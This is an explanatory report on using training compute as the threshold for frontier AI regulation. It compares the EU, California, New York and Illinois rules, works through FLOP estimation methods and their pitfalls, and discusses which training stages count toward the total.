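# Choosing a measurable threshold for AI regulation: training compute and its alternatives

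## What makes a metric fit to trigger regulation, and why did lawmakers choose training compute?

Several governments now have separate rules for the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models, which can write text, answer questions and produce software. Legislators worry that the strongest of these models could contribute to mass deaths or billion-dollar damage, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. Very few of the many models that developers release come close to being that dangerous, so the law needs a test to identify them. Most of the laws passed so far use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out while training a model. California sets its threshold at 10^26 operations.

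Using danger itself as the trigger would be circular, because the law must determine which models have to be examined, and nobody knows how dangerous a new model is until somebody examines it. Legislators also want some duties to begin before release, while there is still time to prevent harm. They therefore need a proxy, a quantity that they can measure early and cheaply in place of danger and that rises more or less with it. A threshold is the value of that quantity above which a legal duty applies.

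*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by an expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened after vetoing an AI safety bill, defends thresholds as a way to match duties to risks and spare small firms burdens meant for large ones. US labour law similarly exempts businesses with under $500,000 in annual revenue from some record-keeping. The report also acknowledges two drawbacks. Risk varies continuously, so a model just under a threshold of 10^26 operations escapes duties that bind a near-identical model just over it. A threshold also draws attention to what people can measure, even where part of the risk lies elsewhere.

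### Four tests for a metric

A metric used in a statute should be quantifiable, meaning that it can be expressed as one number in a defined unit. The number of people who use a model is quantifiable, but the model's architecture, the way its parts fit together, is not, because there is no scale for ranking one architecture above another.

A metric is measurable when competent people who follow the same rule get nearly the same number at acceptable cost. Many numbers don't meet this standard, including some estimates of risk. One expert may put the chance that a model contributes to a mass-casualty attack at 2 per cent, while another with the same evidence puts it at 0.2 per cent, and a court could do little with either estimate.

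A metric should also be knowable before deployment, meaning that the figure, or a usable estimate of it, is available before the developer releases the model or otherwise puts it to use. Users are easy to count, but only after release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gives two reasons for this requirement. Developers who learn early that a law covers them can prepare, and some duties make no sense after release. For example, a rule on handling training data is of little use if the developer discovers only after release that it applied.

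A metric is externally verifiable if someone other than the developer can check it. A developer can count its training data exactly, well before release, but outsiders may have no way of seeing any of it. The California group had in mind the cautionary example of an earlier New York AI rule, which let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them. The usual result is what researchers call null compliance, in which firms publish nothing and outsiders cannot tell an exempt firm from one that is ignoring the rule.

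California has since written versions of the last three tests into law, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. When the department reviews the law's definitions each year, it must consider how early developers can tell whether the law covers them, how complex that determination is, and whether other parties can verify it.

A metric must pass all four tests and also correlate, at least roughly, with how dangerous a model is. The number of letters in a model's name passes the tests but is unrelated to danger. The *Commentary* by LawAI, a legal research institute, on a draft of the California report adds that a definition should resist circumvention and stay flexible.

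### What training compute measures

An AI model of this kind is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. During training, computers run a huge number of examples through the model and gradually adjust the parameters so that its predictions improve. Each adjustment takes multiplications and additions, mostly on numbers stored in a format called floating point, which can represent both very large and very small values. Training compute is therefore usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

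FLOP is a count of the operations a machine performs, while FLOP/s is the number it performs per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares FLOP to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s would then be the car's speed.

An Nvidia A100, a chip that many developers have used for training, is rated at 312 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Reaching 10^26 operations would take 10,000 such chips about a year, and longer in practice, because real training runs fall short of the rated speed.

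Training begins with pre-training, usually the largest run, in which the model picks up general knowledge from a very large body of data. In post-training, developers may fine-tune the model on a narrower set of examples or use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Legislators have to decide how much post-training compute counts towards the total. Training thresholds exclude inference, the computation a finished model uses to produce each answer. One answer takes far less compute than a training run, but the sum over hundreds of millions of users can exceed the training total many times over.

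### Heim and Koessler's case for compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), written when the American and European rules were new, makes the fullest case for the metric. It argues that training compute has six features that suit it to regulation.

The property Heim and Koessler call most important, and perhaps most controversial, is that compute tracks risk. They argue that more compute lowers a model's loss, the amount of error in its predictions, along fairly regular curves that researchers call scaling laws. Lower loss tends to bring greater capability, which makes misuse more dangerous. Greater capability also attracts more users, who rely on the model more heavily, so its failures do more harm. Heim and Koessler grant that each of these links is loose, and they describe compute as "a very crude proxy for risk".

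They also consider compute easy to measure. A developer can calculate it from the model's specifications or from hardware records, and the unit does not become outdated as a benchmark (a standard test of ability) does once models master it. There was no standard way to measure compute when they wrote, but they thought this was tolerable because the compute used to train leading models was growing fourfold a year, so a factor-of-two error equaled about six months of growth. An error of that size matters less to a regulator surveying the whole field than to a developer whose model is close to the threshold.

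Heim and Koessler's claim that compute is hard to circumvent holds only for a fixed training method. With a given architecture and algorithm, a developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold gets a weaker model, whereas a developer might train a model to fail a particular benchmark without losing any capability that matters. But better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Heim and Koessler class this as natural progress rather than evasion, which is fair to developers, but the regulator still misses the model.

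Developers can estimate training compute early because they budget for it. A leading model can occupy tens of thousands of chips, and no company commits that much hardware without an estimate. Heim and Koessler rate compute as easier to verify than capability evaluations, which test what a trained model can do. They add that the owners of rented data centres can confirm how much computation a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests the opposite, because outsiders can rerun a capability evaluation, while checking compute may require monitoring a developer's hardware.

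Finally, training cost rises with compute. At an optimistic rental price of $1.80 an hour for Nvidia's H100 chip, the final training run would cost an estimated $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, excluding staff and earlier experiments. A high enough threshold therefore exempts start-ups and university laboratories. It exempts fewer of them over time, because the compute a dollar buys from AI chips is estimated to double roughly every two years.

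Heim and Koessler treat the choice of metric as one of five linked questions: which risks the law should counter, which models could pose them, which metric corresponds to the features of those models, at what value of the metric the risks begin, and what developers must do above that value. In rough terms, Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden issued in October 2023, addressed serious threats to security and public safety from advanced general-purpose models, used training compute as the metric, set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and required developers above it to report to the government. Someone can accept compute as the metric and still think 10^26 is the wrong value, or accept both and object to the duties. But the answers constrain one another, since Heim and Koessler would set a higher threshold for stricter duties.

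Their central claim is that metrics that are easier to measure usually track risk less closely. In a first-pass ranking of eleven metrics, they rate compute high for ease of measurement and medium for correlation with risk, while they rate direct estimates of risk low for ease and high for correlation. The number of users is an exception, rated high for ease and, for some risks, high for correlation too, but it comes too late to serve as an early test. These ratings are the two researchers' judgements, and they present the comparison of the lesser metrics as preliminary.

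They use this trade-off to derive a rule for matching metrics to duties. A crude metric should trigger duties that cost little and are easy to reverse, such as notifying a regulator or testing the model, and costly or lasting duties should wait for better evidence. Compute then serves as an initial filter that selects models for closer scrutiny, and the results of that scrutiny determine what the developer must do. They claim only that compute was the best initial filter available in 2024, and leave open how good a filter it is. The California group endorsed the same role less enthusiastically, concluding that compute thresholds "if … used at all" may function best as an initial filter and that regulators should not rely on them alone.

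### Precedents in other fields

Simple first tests like this are common outside AI. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks of their services. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether contaminants exceed a set concentration, and does a thorough assessment only if they do. Heim and Koessler cite both examples. The California group adds the example of US banks with $250 billion or more in assets, which the Federal Reserve supervises more closely.

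The US Clean Air Act offers a closer parallel to an AI developer's position. It requires permits for facilities that emit, *or have the potential to emit*, 100 or 250 tons a year of a regulated pollutant, depending on the type of plant. Potential emissions are a forecast, as compute is before training starts. But the pollutant is itself harmful, unlike the arithmetic operations that a compute threshold counts. The US limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products also measures a harmful substance directly.

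Europe's data-protection law, the GDPR, requires an impact assessment from organisations that process certain personal data "on a large scale", but it doesn't set a number. Member states had to set their own thresholds, which differed, though most were based on the number of people whose data an organisation handles. AI bills that refer only to "advanced systems" risk similar inconsistency.

### The thresholds in law

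The table gives the main compute thresholds. The figures for the executive order and the EU come from the legal texts as Heim and Koessler quote them, and California's comes from the California Department of Technology. The New York and Illinois thresholds come from a think-tank analysis, the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) supplies New York's dates, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) confirms that Illinois has enacted its law.

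| Law | Threshold | What crossing it brings | Dates and status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations; more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Reports to the government on training plans, security and safety tests | Issued 30 October 2023; revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of "systemic risk"; duties to notify, evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents and secure the model | Adopted 13 June 2024; in force since August 2024 |
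| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports; further duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Signed 29 September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Duties close to California's, with the same revenue line | Signed December 2025; amended 27 March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | Transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting | Enacted by August 2026 |

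The EU and US thresholds differ tenfold because they were meant to cover different models. The EU wanted to cover models already at the frontier. By July 2024 one developer had reported a model above 10^25, and outside estimates put GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra there too. Biden's order was aimed at models that did not yet exist. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the first to pass 10^26 was Grok 3, in February 2025. The order's lower threshold for biology was more doubtful. Heim and Koessler point out that there is little research on scaling laws for biological models, and that specialised biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, which would bring many more developers into scope.

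California and the EU both rely on developers knowing a model's training compute early. California's definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has begun training a model and "intends to use" enough compute to cross the threshold. In the EU, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks if a model meets the threshold or will meet it. The EU presumes that a model above 10^25 floating-point operations poses systemic risk, but the developer can argue that it doesn't, which is roughly how an initial filter should work.

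California's record on why legislators chose compute has more to do with who would bear the burden of regulation than with how well the number of training operations predicts harm. A supporting statement in a California Legislature analysis of SB 53 stressed that the bill reached only companies "spending hundreds of millions of dollars" on their most advanced models. The statute's findings, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, refer to tracking the frontier while "avoiding burdening smaller companies". This is Heim and Koessler's cost argument, and it is a good reason to set a high threshold, but it does not establish that danger begins at 10^26 operations.

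Lawmakers also settled on training compute partly by copying earlier rules. The figure of 10^26 first appeared in Biden's order and stayed in use after the order ended. New York's legislature originally added a $100 million compute-cost floor and coverage of distilled models, meaning smaller models trained to copy a larger one. It dropped both in March 2026 in favour of California's wording. Illinois matches California, and so does the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft in Congress that would override state laws on AI-model development for three years. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that nobody has formally introduced the draft. The Center for Data Innovation sees "no strong technical basis" for any of these definitions. Agreement between the states lets developers apply one test in several places, but it adds no independent evidence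 that the number is right.

California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027, and the duties attached to those definitions may soon grow. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported that on 18 November 2026 Newsom proposed emergency powers to shut AI systems down, mandatory third-party oversight and a cap on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish and report information, and Heim and Koessler would let a crude proxy trigger duties of that sort. By their reasoning, a power to shut a system down should depend on a measure more closely tied to the risk than training compute is.

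## How is a model's training compute calculated?

Developers can calculate the total number of operations in a training run in two ways. The architecture method uses the model's design and the amount of training data. The hardware method uses the number of chips, how long they ran and how close they came to full speed. If a developer has good records, the two results should nearly agree.

### The architecture method

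Most large language models are transformers, which consist mainly of layers that multiply lists of numbers by large grids of parameters. Developers split the training text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model represents each token as a list of numbers.

A layer that receives three numbers and produces two has six parameters, one for each pairing of an input with an output. The computer multiplies each parameter by its input and adds the result to a running total, so it performs two operations per parameter, or 12 in all. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide by the research organisation Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, gives the general rule that a layer connecting N inputs to M outputs has about N × M parameters and needs about 2 × N × M operations.

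The forward pass runs a token through every layer and takes about two operations per parameter. The training software then compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and works back through the layers to find where the error came from. This backward pass involves two calculations in each layer. One finds how the error would change if the layer's parameters changed, which shows how to adjust them. The other finds how the error would change if the layer's inputs changed, which the software needs to do the same calculations for the layer below. Each calculation takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes about four operations per parameter. Adjusting the parameters also takes arithmetic, but developers usually do it once for a large batch of tokens, so it adds very little per token.

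Two operations forward and four backward make six for each parameter and each token:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If the developer trains the model on the same text twice, the text's tokens count twice.

A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens has a training compute of 6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 9 × 10^24 FLOP. This is 10 per cent below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

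The six is an approximation. The formula slightly overestimates the arithmetic for parameters stored in a look-up table, because looking up a token's numbers takes no arithmetic. It underestimates the arithmetic for attention, the step that relates each token to the ones before it. Attention involves arithmetic between tokens as well as between tokens and parameters, and this extra work grows with the number of tokens the model processes at once. In a standard transformer, it adds a fraction of roughly n / (12 × d) to the formula's result, where n is the number of tokens processed at once and d is the model's width, the number of values that represent each token inside the model. For a model 12,000 values wide, the extra work adds less than 6 per cent at 8,000 tokens and nearly 90 per cent at 128,000.

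Developers can limit this extra compute by training on long texts only in a separate phase. The training plan in *In-Place Indic Tokenizer Expansion and Continual Pretraining of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B* (2026), for example, uses sequences of 8,192 tokens for broad training and 131,072 tokens only for the long-context phase.

*Apertus 1.5* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, provides figures for a rough check of the formula. In the first stage of training the 8-billion-parameter model, each chip processed 5,474 tokens a second, which is 263 trillion FLOP/s by the formula. The developers' logs show 300 trillion, 14 per cent more. Attention probably explains much of the difference, but rounding the parameter count to 8 billion may also contribute.

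For a mixture-of-experts model, P in the formula must be the number of active parameters, meaning those used for each token. Such a model contains many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small routing component sends each token to only a few of them. The other experts do no arithmetic for that token. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the rules behind the organisation's database of models, therefore counts only the active experts. Qwen3.5-397B, an open Chinese model, has 397 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion for each token, so using the larger number in the formula would overstate its training compute by a factor of about 23.

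Mixture-of-experts models also run faster, but by less than the saving in arithmetic would suggest. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a guide to post-training, lists a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that generates about 155 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100 chip, while a conventional ("dense") 32-billion-parameter model generates about 46. The mixture-of-experts model does roughly a tenth of the arithmetic per token but is only about three times as fast, because a chip also spends time moving numbers in and out of memory. This gap between arithmetic and time is the main difficulty with the hardware method.

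### The hardware method

A chip's specification sheet gives its peak speed. Multiplying that speed by the number of chips and the length of the run gives the most operations the chips could have performed. Real runs fall short, so the developer also multiplies by utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieved:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the duration in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U is utilisation.

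Suppose that the developer of the invented model used 16,000 H100 chips, each with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s, for 1.42 million seconds, a little over 16 days. At full speed the chips would have performed 2.25 × 10^25 operations. At 40 per cent utilisation the total is 9.0 × 10^24, which agrees with the architecture method. Raising utilisation by five percentage points, to 45 per cent, brings the total to 1.01 × 10^25, which is above the threshold at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

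Chips fall short of their peak speed because they wait for data from memory or other chips, and because developers cannot divide every task evenly among thousands of them. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation in large training runs at 30 to 50 per cent. Its earlier guide lists reported figures of 25 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 56.5 per cent for Google's LaMDA. In a test of its training set-up, the Nemotron project measured 254 to 261 trillion FLOP/s on each Nvidia H200 chip, about 26 per cent of the chip's peak. Assuming 40 per cent for that run would have overstated its compute by about 50 per cent.

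The developer of the invented model doesn't have to guess utilisation, because it knows P and D. The usual way to measure utilisation is to divide the number of operations the model's design requires by the number the chips could have performed in the same time. For the invented model, that is 9.0 × 10^24 divided by 2.25 × 10^25, or 40 per cent. But if the developer puts this 40 per cent into the hardware formula, it gets back the 9.0 × 10^24 it started with. The hardware method is an independent check only when the utilisation figure comes from somewhere else, such as counters on the chips.

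The hardware formula needs the share of its peak speed that a chip delivers, but "utilisation" can also mean the share of time the chip is active, and the two can be confused. *Estimating LLM training FLOPs on the NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano*, an experiment on a small Nvidia computer, tried to imitate serious training runs by looking for runs in which monitoring software showed the chip active at least 80 per cent of the time. A chip can be active that often and still deliver only a third of its peak speed, because it counts as active even when it is working slowly.

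Another error is to multiply a speed by a duration that doesn't cover the same periods of training. The Apertus developers found that, for part of their training, dividing tokens by elapsed time gave a speed roughly 30 per cent below the sustained speed. Multiplying the sustained speed by all the elapsed time in that part would overstate its compute by more than 40 per cent.

For these reasons, most guidance prefers the architecture method when the details are available. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, published by an association of large AI developers, calls it more precise but accepts the hardware method for a first assessment. *Please Report Your Compute*, an opinion article in a computing journal, also considers it generally more accurate, but notes that the hardware method is often easier for complicated designs. The hardware method also suits people outside the company who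 know about the chips but not the model.

Profilers, which are programs meant to count operations automatically, do not yet solve the problem. Epoch AI found that they can be very inaccurate, partly because they ignore types of operation they were not programmed to count.

### The European Commission's rules

The official instructions are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission published the guidelines on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties they explain took effect. The annex describes both methods and gives their formulas. Developers may use either method or a different one. If the number of chips changed during training, they calculate the compute for each period separately and add the results.

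The European Commission asks developers for an estimate of training compute that is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. Developers must also document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. The Commission says it allows this margin because precise estimates are difficult, for instance when a developer makes one before training ends.

That margin is wide for a model near the threshold. If the invented model's developer reports 9.0 × 10^24, the true total could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. For any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25, the true total could fall on either side of the threshold, and the annex has no rule for such cases. The tolerance alone would allow either the 40 per cent or the 45 per cent calculation. The duty to use best judgement should rule out the 45 per cent calculation, because a developer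 that knows its parameters and tokens has good evidence for 40.

The annex restricts the formula 6 × P × D to "large" dense transformers, for which attention adds little computation. The footnote that defines "large" seems to contain a mistake. It compares the model's number of parameters with one-twelfth of the number of tokens the model reads at once, but it should use the model's width instead of its number of parameters. As written, a model with a million parameters that reads 128,000 tokens at once would count as large, because a twelfth of 128,000 is less than 11,000. The footnote therefore excludes almost no models, and it allows the formula even for long-context training, where the formula could miss almost half of the operations.

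The Commission uses eight unnamed models, most with one to four billion parameters, to justify a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose. Model A has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, for a total of 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the threshold. Model C has only 600 million parameters but exceeds the threshold, at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

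The Commission used the hardware method for two of the eight, and both results depend heavily on the assumed utilisation. Model B, an image generator, was trained for 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. The Commission assumed a peak of 300 trillion FLOP/s per chip and 50 per cent utilisation, which gives about 10^23 FLOP. At 40 per cent, the total would be 8.6 × 10^22, below the 10^23 threshold. The Commission doesn't explain in the annex why it chose 50 per cent, which is the top of Epoch AI's typical range.

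The second example looks even less plausible. Model H, a language model with one billion parameters, used 370,000 hours on H100 chips. If the chips again ran at 50 per cent of their peak, that comes to 6.5 × 10^23 operations. The architecture formula gives that total only if the model was trained on about 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as any other model on the list. Either the chips ran far below 50 per cent, or the 370,000 hours included work that the formula leaves out.

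### A real calculation in the EU format

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker et al., 2026) contains one of the more detailed calculations to follow the Commission's hardware method. The larger model in the paper, Thomson-1.0-Large, is a version of Qwen3.5-397B that the media and information company Thomson Reuters trained further, mainly for work in law, tax and journalism. All stages of this training ran on Nvidia B200 chips, each with a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

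Training began with continued pre-training on new text. The model then went through two stages of preference training, in which it learned from pairs of better and worse answers, followed by two stages of reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, a separate group of 32 chips ran "judge" models that scored the model's answers.

| Stage | Chips | Seconds | Utilisation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
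| Continued pre-training | 128 | 1,021,968 | 85% | 2.50 × 10^23 |
| Preference training, stage 1 | 64 | 22,320 | 66% | 2.13 × 10^21 |
| Preference training, stage 2 | 64 | 34,020 | 66% | 3.25 × 10^21 |
| Reinforcement learning, stage 1 | 208 | 230,400 | 35% | 3.76 × 10^22 |
| Judges, stage 1 | 32 | 230,400 | 35% | 5.80 × 10^21 |
| Reinforcement learning, stage 2 | 224 | 494,208 | 56% | 1.40 × 10^23 |
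| Judges, stage 2 | 32 | 494,208 | 56% | 2.00 × 10^22 |
| **Total** | | | | **4.60 × 10^23** |

The total leaves out the computation that Qwen's developer had already used on the original model. Whether to include it depends on which activities count toward the threshold.

At a uniform 30 per cent utilisation, the total would have been about 2.1 × 10^23. The total from the stage-by-stage figures is 2.2 times as large. Chen and colleagues call the 30 per cent assumption conservative, but a regulator would consider it the opposite, because a low utilisation figure reduces the estimate of a model's training compute and makes the model appear less likely to cross a threshold.

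The higher figures are not clearly more accurate. The developers measured utilisation while training a much smaller model and applied the results to the large one. According to Epoch AI, large models tend to achieve lower utilisation because their data has to travel between more chips. Epoch AI also considers utilisation above 75 per cent very unlikely even on a single chip, whereas the Thomson calculation assumes 85 per cent across 128 chips.

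The architecture method also makes the 85 per cent figure look doubtful. *Thomson* describes a budget of 200 billion tokens for continued pre-training, and the model has 17 billion active parameters. Six times the product of these numbers is 2.0 × 10^22 operations, about a twelfth of the figure in the table. The two would match only if the chips had run at about 7 per cent of peak. Counting all 397 billion parameters gives 4.8 × 10^23 operations, which is more than the chips could have performed at full speed. Chen and colleagues present the architecture method as an independent cross-check but give no result for it.

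One possible explanation is that 85 per cent is the share of time the chips were busy. Another is that the large model trained on more tokens than the stated budget. If the architecture figure is right for that stage, the overall total falls by half, to about 2.3 × 10^23.

Reinforcement learning adds a different uncertainty because the workload changes as the model writes answers of different lengths and waits for them to be scored. The utilisation estimate for the second stage is 56.3 per cent, plus or minus 19.3 percentage points. This makes the compute estimate uncertain by about a third for that stage, but only by about an eighth for the total.

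Despite these doubts, the total is below the EU threshold of 10^25 operations. Even at 100 per cent utilisation, the chips would have performed 7.1 × 10^23 operations, about one-fourteenth of that threshold. A developer can therefore start by multiplying the number of chips, the training time in seconds and each chip's peak speed. If the result is well under the threshold, the developer does not need to estimate utilisation.

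### Where the counting rules leave room

Apart from utilisation, several technical conventions can change the result. The simplest is how to count a multiplication followed by an addition. Chips usually perform the pair as a single instruction, called a fused multiply-add, and some profilers count it as one operation. Chip makers normally count it as two when they state peak speeds, and so does Epoch AI. The Commission's annex doesn't mention the issue, but the factor of six in its formula counts multiplications and additions separately. Counting each pair once would give 3 × P × D.

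Number formats also complicate the calculation. Computers can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and shorter formats are less precise but faster. An H100's peak speed doubles when it moves from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. The Commission and the Frontier Model Forum both count every operation equally, whatever the precision, and the Forum argues that capability depends mainly on the number of operations. Under this rule, the format doesn't affect the architecture method, but the hardware method has to use the peak speed for the format the developer used. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, a medical language model whose paper reported the chip and the training time but not the precision or whether the run used the chip's specialised circuits. Those omissions alone could change the estimate by a factor of four.

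Because operations count equally whatever their number format, a developer that switches to a format twice as fast, at the same utilisation, reaches 10^25 operations in half the time and for about half the money. Improvements in chips also lower the cost of reaching a fixed threshold.

Whether integer operations count toward a threshold is more a legal question than a measurement problem. The EU AI Act measures computation "in floating point operations", while the threshold in Biden's order covers both integer and floating-point operations, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025). A developer that trained a model with integer arithmetic could therefore argue that the EU threshold did not apply. The Frontier Model Forum would count integer operations like any others. The question has little practical importance as long as most training uses floating-point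 numbers. Heim and Koessler observed that it did, but expected that this might change.

A training compute estimate can be too high if it uses the wrong speed from a chip's specification sheet. Nvidia's chips can skip some of the work when many of the numbers are zeros in a regular pattern, and the company often advertises this faster "sparse" speed. For an H100, it is twice the ordinary, or dense, speed. Epoch AI regards the sparse speed as relevant only to running a finished model. Chen and colleagues correctly used the dense speed for their B200s.

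The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, called activations. Storing them all can fill a chip's memory, so many developers discard some and calculate them again later, which is called recomputation. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two operations per parameter to the usual six, an increase of a third. The Commission says developers need not count recomputed activations, and the Frontier Model Forum says they should be left out because they don't make the model more capable. The architecture method leaves them out automatically, but counters on a chip include them, so a utilisation figure based on those counters will be too high. In the invented example, repeating three-eighths of the forward pass would raise the figure from 40 to 45 per cent.

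The table shows how much each mistake would change a model's calculated training compute, and which models it would put on the wrong side of the EU threshold.

| Mistake | Effect on the total | Correct totals that it would misclassify at 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Using all the parameters of a model like Qwen3.5-397B | 23 times too high | 4.3 × 10^23 to 10^25 |
| Using the sparse peak speed, or that of a format twice as fast | Twice too high | 5.0 × 10^24 to 10^25 |
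| Counting a multiply-add as one operation | Half the correct figure | 10^25 to 2.0 × 10^25 |
| Including a full recomputation of activations | One-third too high | 7.5 × 10^24 to 10^25 |
| Assuming 45% utilisation when the true figure is 40% | One-eighth too high | 8.9 × 10^24 to 10^25 |
| Leaving out minor operations, within the Frontier Model Forum's 5% allowance | Up to 5% too low | 10^25 to 1.05 × 10^25 |

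Only the mixture-of-experts mistake is big enough to move a model across the tenfold gap between the EU threshold and the American ones. It is also the easiest to avoid, because a developer knows how many parameters are active. Factor-of-two errors don't matter for most models, but they could change the classification of any model within a factor of two of a threshold, so a law should specify those conventions. The 5 per cent allowance hardly matters for classification, even though 5 per cent of 10^25 is 5 × 10^23, slightly more than the reported total for Thomson.

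New kinds of chip may make the hardware method harder to apply. Some have a transformer's calculations built into their circuits, and others handle larger blocks of numbers in one step, so their peak ratings may not measure the same unit of work as Nvidia's. For developers that mix chip types, the Commission recommends averaging their peak speeds, weighted by the number of chips of each type. This works if all the ratings count operations the same way and every type runs at similar utilisation for the same length of time. The architecture method mostly avoids the problem because its formula depends on the model's design and data, not the hardware.

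## Which computation counts towards the total?

A developer can correct a wrong utilisation figure from its own records, but whoever writes the rule has to decide whether the total should include fine-tuning, experiments or the computation another model used to generate text for the training set. That decision can move a model across a threshold even when all the developer's figures are correct.

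The developer of the invented model used 9.0 × 10^24 operations for pre-training. Suppose it also used 1.2 × 10^24 for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, 0.8 × 10^24 to generate synthetic data (training material written by a model), and 5.0 × 10^24 on experiments and discarded versions. The total is 9.0 × 10^24, 1.02 × 10^25, 1.10 × 10^25 or 1.6 × 10^25, depending on where the count stops. Only the first is below the EU threshold of 10^25. The largest is 78 per cent above the smallest, while the European Commission tolerates an error of 30 per cent. All four are far below the American threshold of 10^26, but a model that used ten times as much computation would raise the same problem there.

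The main rules and proposals differ in which computation they count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. California's SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary by Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025). The EU AI Act goes further. Its recital 111, part of the explanatory text before the articles, covers activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment" and lists synthetic data generation as an example. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) turn this into a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, apart from a list of exceptions.

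The other two proposals come from outside government. *Measuring Training Compute*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, leaves out work that doesn't end up in the final model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) objects that the Forum represents industry interests and that its exclusions would create loopholes. It recommends that developers count nearly everything a project used.

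In the table, a teacher is the larger model that a distilled "student" copies. A reward model is a separate model that scores answers during reinforcement learning.

| Activity | Heim and Koessler | SB 53 | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | No | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes, unless it only reduces risk |
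| Generating synthetic data | No | Not listed | Not addressed | Yes, unless the data are public | Yes |
| Training a teacher | No | Not listed | Not addressed | No | Yes |
| Training a reward model | No | Not listed | Not addressed | No | Yes, by implication |
| Discarded runs and experiments | No | Not listed | No | No, if only people learn from them | Yes |
| **Total for the invented model** | **9.0 × 10^24** | **1.02 × 10^25** | **1.02 × 10^25** | **1.10 × 10^25** | **1.6 × 10^25** |

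The "probably" is an inference, because the Forum doesn't state that post-training counts. It does discuss post-trained variants of one model that "each exceed a compute threshold", which suggests that each has its own total. The last column could be higher, because Casper and colleagues would count recomputed activations, which the Commission and the Forum leave out. Recomputing all activations during pre-training would add another 3.0 × 10^24.

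### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Heim and Koessler give three reasons for counting only pre-training compute. First, scaling laws relate a model's performance to its pre-training compute, and there is no comparable evidence for a total that includes later stages. Second, fine-tuning usually uses only about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training. The largest share they knew of was about 14 per cent, apart from Swift, a small robotics model whose fine-tuning took about twice as much compute as its pre-training. Third, developers fine-tune the same model many times, often at other companies. Measuring, reporting and testing every version again would be a heavy burden and would subject many more firms to the rules.

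The claim about size has held up least well. In a 2025 article with policy writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI estimated that pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of the total at the time the EU drafted its law, which roughly fits Heim and Koessler's figures. But for R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reinforcement learning used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. Epoch AI also estimated that the compute for reasoning training, which teaches models to work through problems in steps, was growing tenfold every three to five months. Pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year.

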